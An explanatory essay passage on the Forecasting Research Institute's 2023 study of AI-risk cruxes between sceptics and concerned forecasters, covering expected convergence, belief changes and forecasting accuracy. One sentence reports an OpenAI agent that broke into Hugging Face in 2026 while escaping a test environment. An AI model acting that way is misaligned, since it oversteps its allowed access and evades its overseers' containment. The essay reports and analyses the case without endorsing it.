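| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
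| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the finding comes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The gap between Blake and Yael would widen to 30.3 points with the finding and narrow to 19.2 points without it. The method combines their two probabilities for the finding into one by converting each to odds, taking the square root of the product and converting the result back to a probability, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the two gaps by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points.

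That is one point less than the current gap, a reduction of just under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues got 5.35% because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

Even this small reduction depends on giving Blake's forecast some weight. By Yael's own probabilities, a 31.5% chance of rising to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of falling to 19.4% average to 22.9%, Yael's starting point. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. Yael should move closer to Blake, on average, only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

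Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The answer would reduce disagreement much more for some pairs. It would remove about 23% of the disagreement, in expectation, between Flint, a sceptic who gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. Other pairs would end up further apart. The question was still the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

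The finding would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned camp lowering its estimate slightly if there is no such finding by 2030. No question could have been expected to move the sceptics very far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

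The question may also be hard to settle. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found the wording confusing and thought one condition could be much harder to meet than the others for a model that needs specialised servers. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did something closely related, but escaping a test environment doesn't by itself show all three abilities.

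### Questions that would widen the gap

Questions about economic growth, which Christiano used to define takeoff, were a poor way to bring the camps together. The median member of either camp would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the American economy had grown by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. Whether world growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070 was the most informative question for the concerned camp, but the answer would be expected to leave the median pair further apart.

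The participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano and Yudkowsky had at least agreed in 2021 on whose view rapid growth would support.

The question that would widen the gap most was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would cut their own estimate of the risk to 6% if it happened. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate.

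For example, Riley's estimate was 30%. It would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at practically zero either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so Riley would most likely end up further from Claire.

The most informative question for the sceptics was their own version of this one, which asked whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't think participants were simply planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But then a public change of mind by Shah or Christiano would mainly persuade people who already trust them.

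### Predicted and actual changes of mind

People who name a crux are predicting how they would react to evidence they haven't seen. The study gave some reason to distrust such predictions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks as governments and the public paid more attention to AI. A specific policy differs from a general rise in attention, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought the two responses seemed inconsistent.

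Participants' answers could also change a lot when they had more time. One question was about two disasters caused by AI before 2030, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, which meant the same events would lower their estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The organisers also found that, with only 11 people in each camp, chance could account for much of the ranking of the cruxes.

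Broadening the question narrowed the gap between the camps far more than any of these cruxes did. The organisers asked about bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned camp's median forecasts implied a 40% chance of at least one of them, and the sceptics' implied 30%. The camps differed mainly on when such an outcome would occur. The concerned camp's forecasts implied a 35% chance before 2100 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the sceptics' implied 7.6% and 20%.

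Both camps also gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. But the median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics thought that a few important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

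Someone who saw only the estimates of 25% and 0.1% might have thought the sceptics considered AI harmless, but many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. The longer horizon corrected that impression, clarifying the sceptics' views without requiring anyone to change their mind. The disagreement about extinction this century remained, and it matters most for deciding how urgently to act.

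### Which camp forecasts better

A commenter on the institute's post suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Another reader replied that this was probably true, but that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This reader also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

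Results from the 2022 tournament have since made the superforecasters' scepticism somewhat less persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more.

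The tournament also included a question about when an AI would win the Olympiad gold medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on. The specialists expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, and it happened in 2025. The superforecasters' ten-year error weakens the case for deferring to them about how soon AI will become powerful, and the two camps' forecasts differed by four centuries on a question close to that. The error doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, which also depends on AI systems' goals and how people respond.

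### Comparison with the alignment researchers

The 2023 study is much better documented than the exchanges between alignment researchers. Every participant gave an estimate of the same risk before and after, and most of those who changed their estimate gave a reason at the time. But the study had no comparison group that discussed AI without looking for cruxes, or that went through the same two months without these discussions. Neither the study nor the history of the 2019–2020 maps can therefore isolate the effect of crux-finding.

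The two camps also started much further apart than many alignment researchers. In 2020, Shlegeris's odds of a catastrophe were 19 times Shah's, while the odds implied by the concerned camp's initial median were 333 times those implied by the sceptics'. Shah and Shlegeris had read many of the same arguments and trusted some of the same people, so a crux that was useless to a superforecaster and a safety researcher might have been useful to them. But they had already heard most of each other's arguments, so they may have had less left to learn.

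Eight weeks is roughly as long as the 2021 MIRI conversations lasted, but much shorter than the period over which alignment researchers read and argued with one another. If a map changes how someone thinks about a problem and so affects their conclusions two years later, a study this short would miss the effect.

The kind of obstacle found in 2023 is more likely to carry over to alignment researchers. The concerned camp was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Ngo had blamed a similar difference for his lack of progress with Yudkowsky, even though both took AI risk seriously. Like Shah, who could describe MIRI's position without finding it convincing, the 2023 participants mostly understood the arguments they continued to reject.

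Scholars in other fields report more movement from adversarial collaborations, though seldom a complete change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One participant said the studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. Those scholars could run experiments together, but the people who mapped alignment's cruxes in 2019 and 2020 had no experiment that could settle them, and most of the questions from 2023 won't resolve until 2030.
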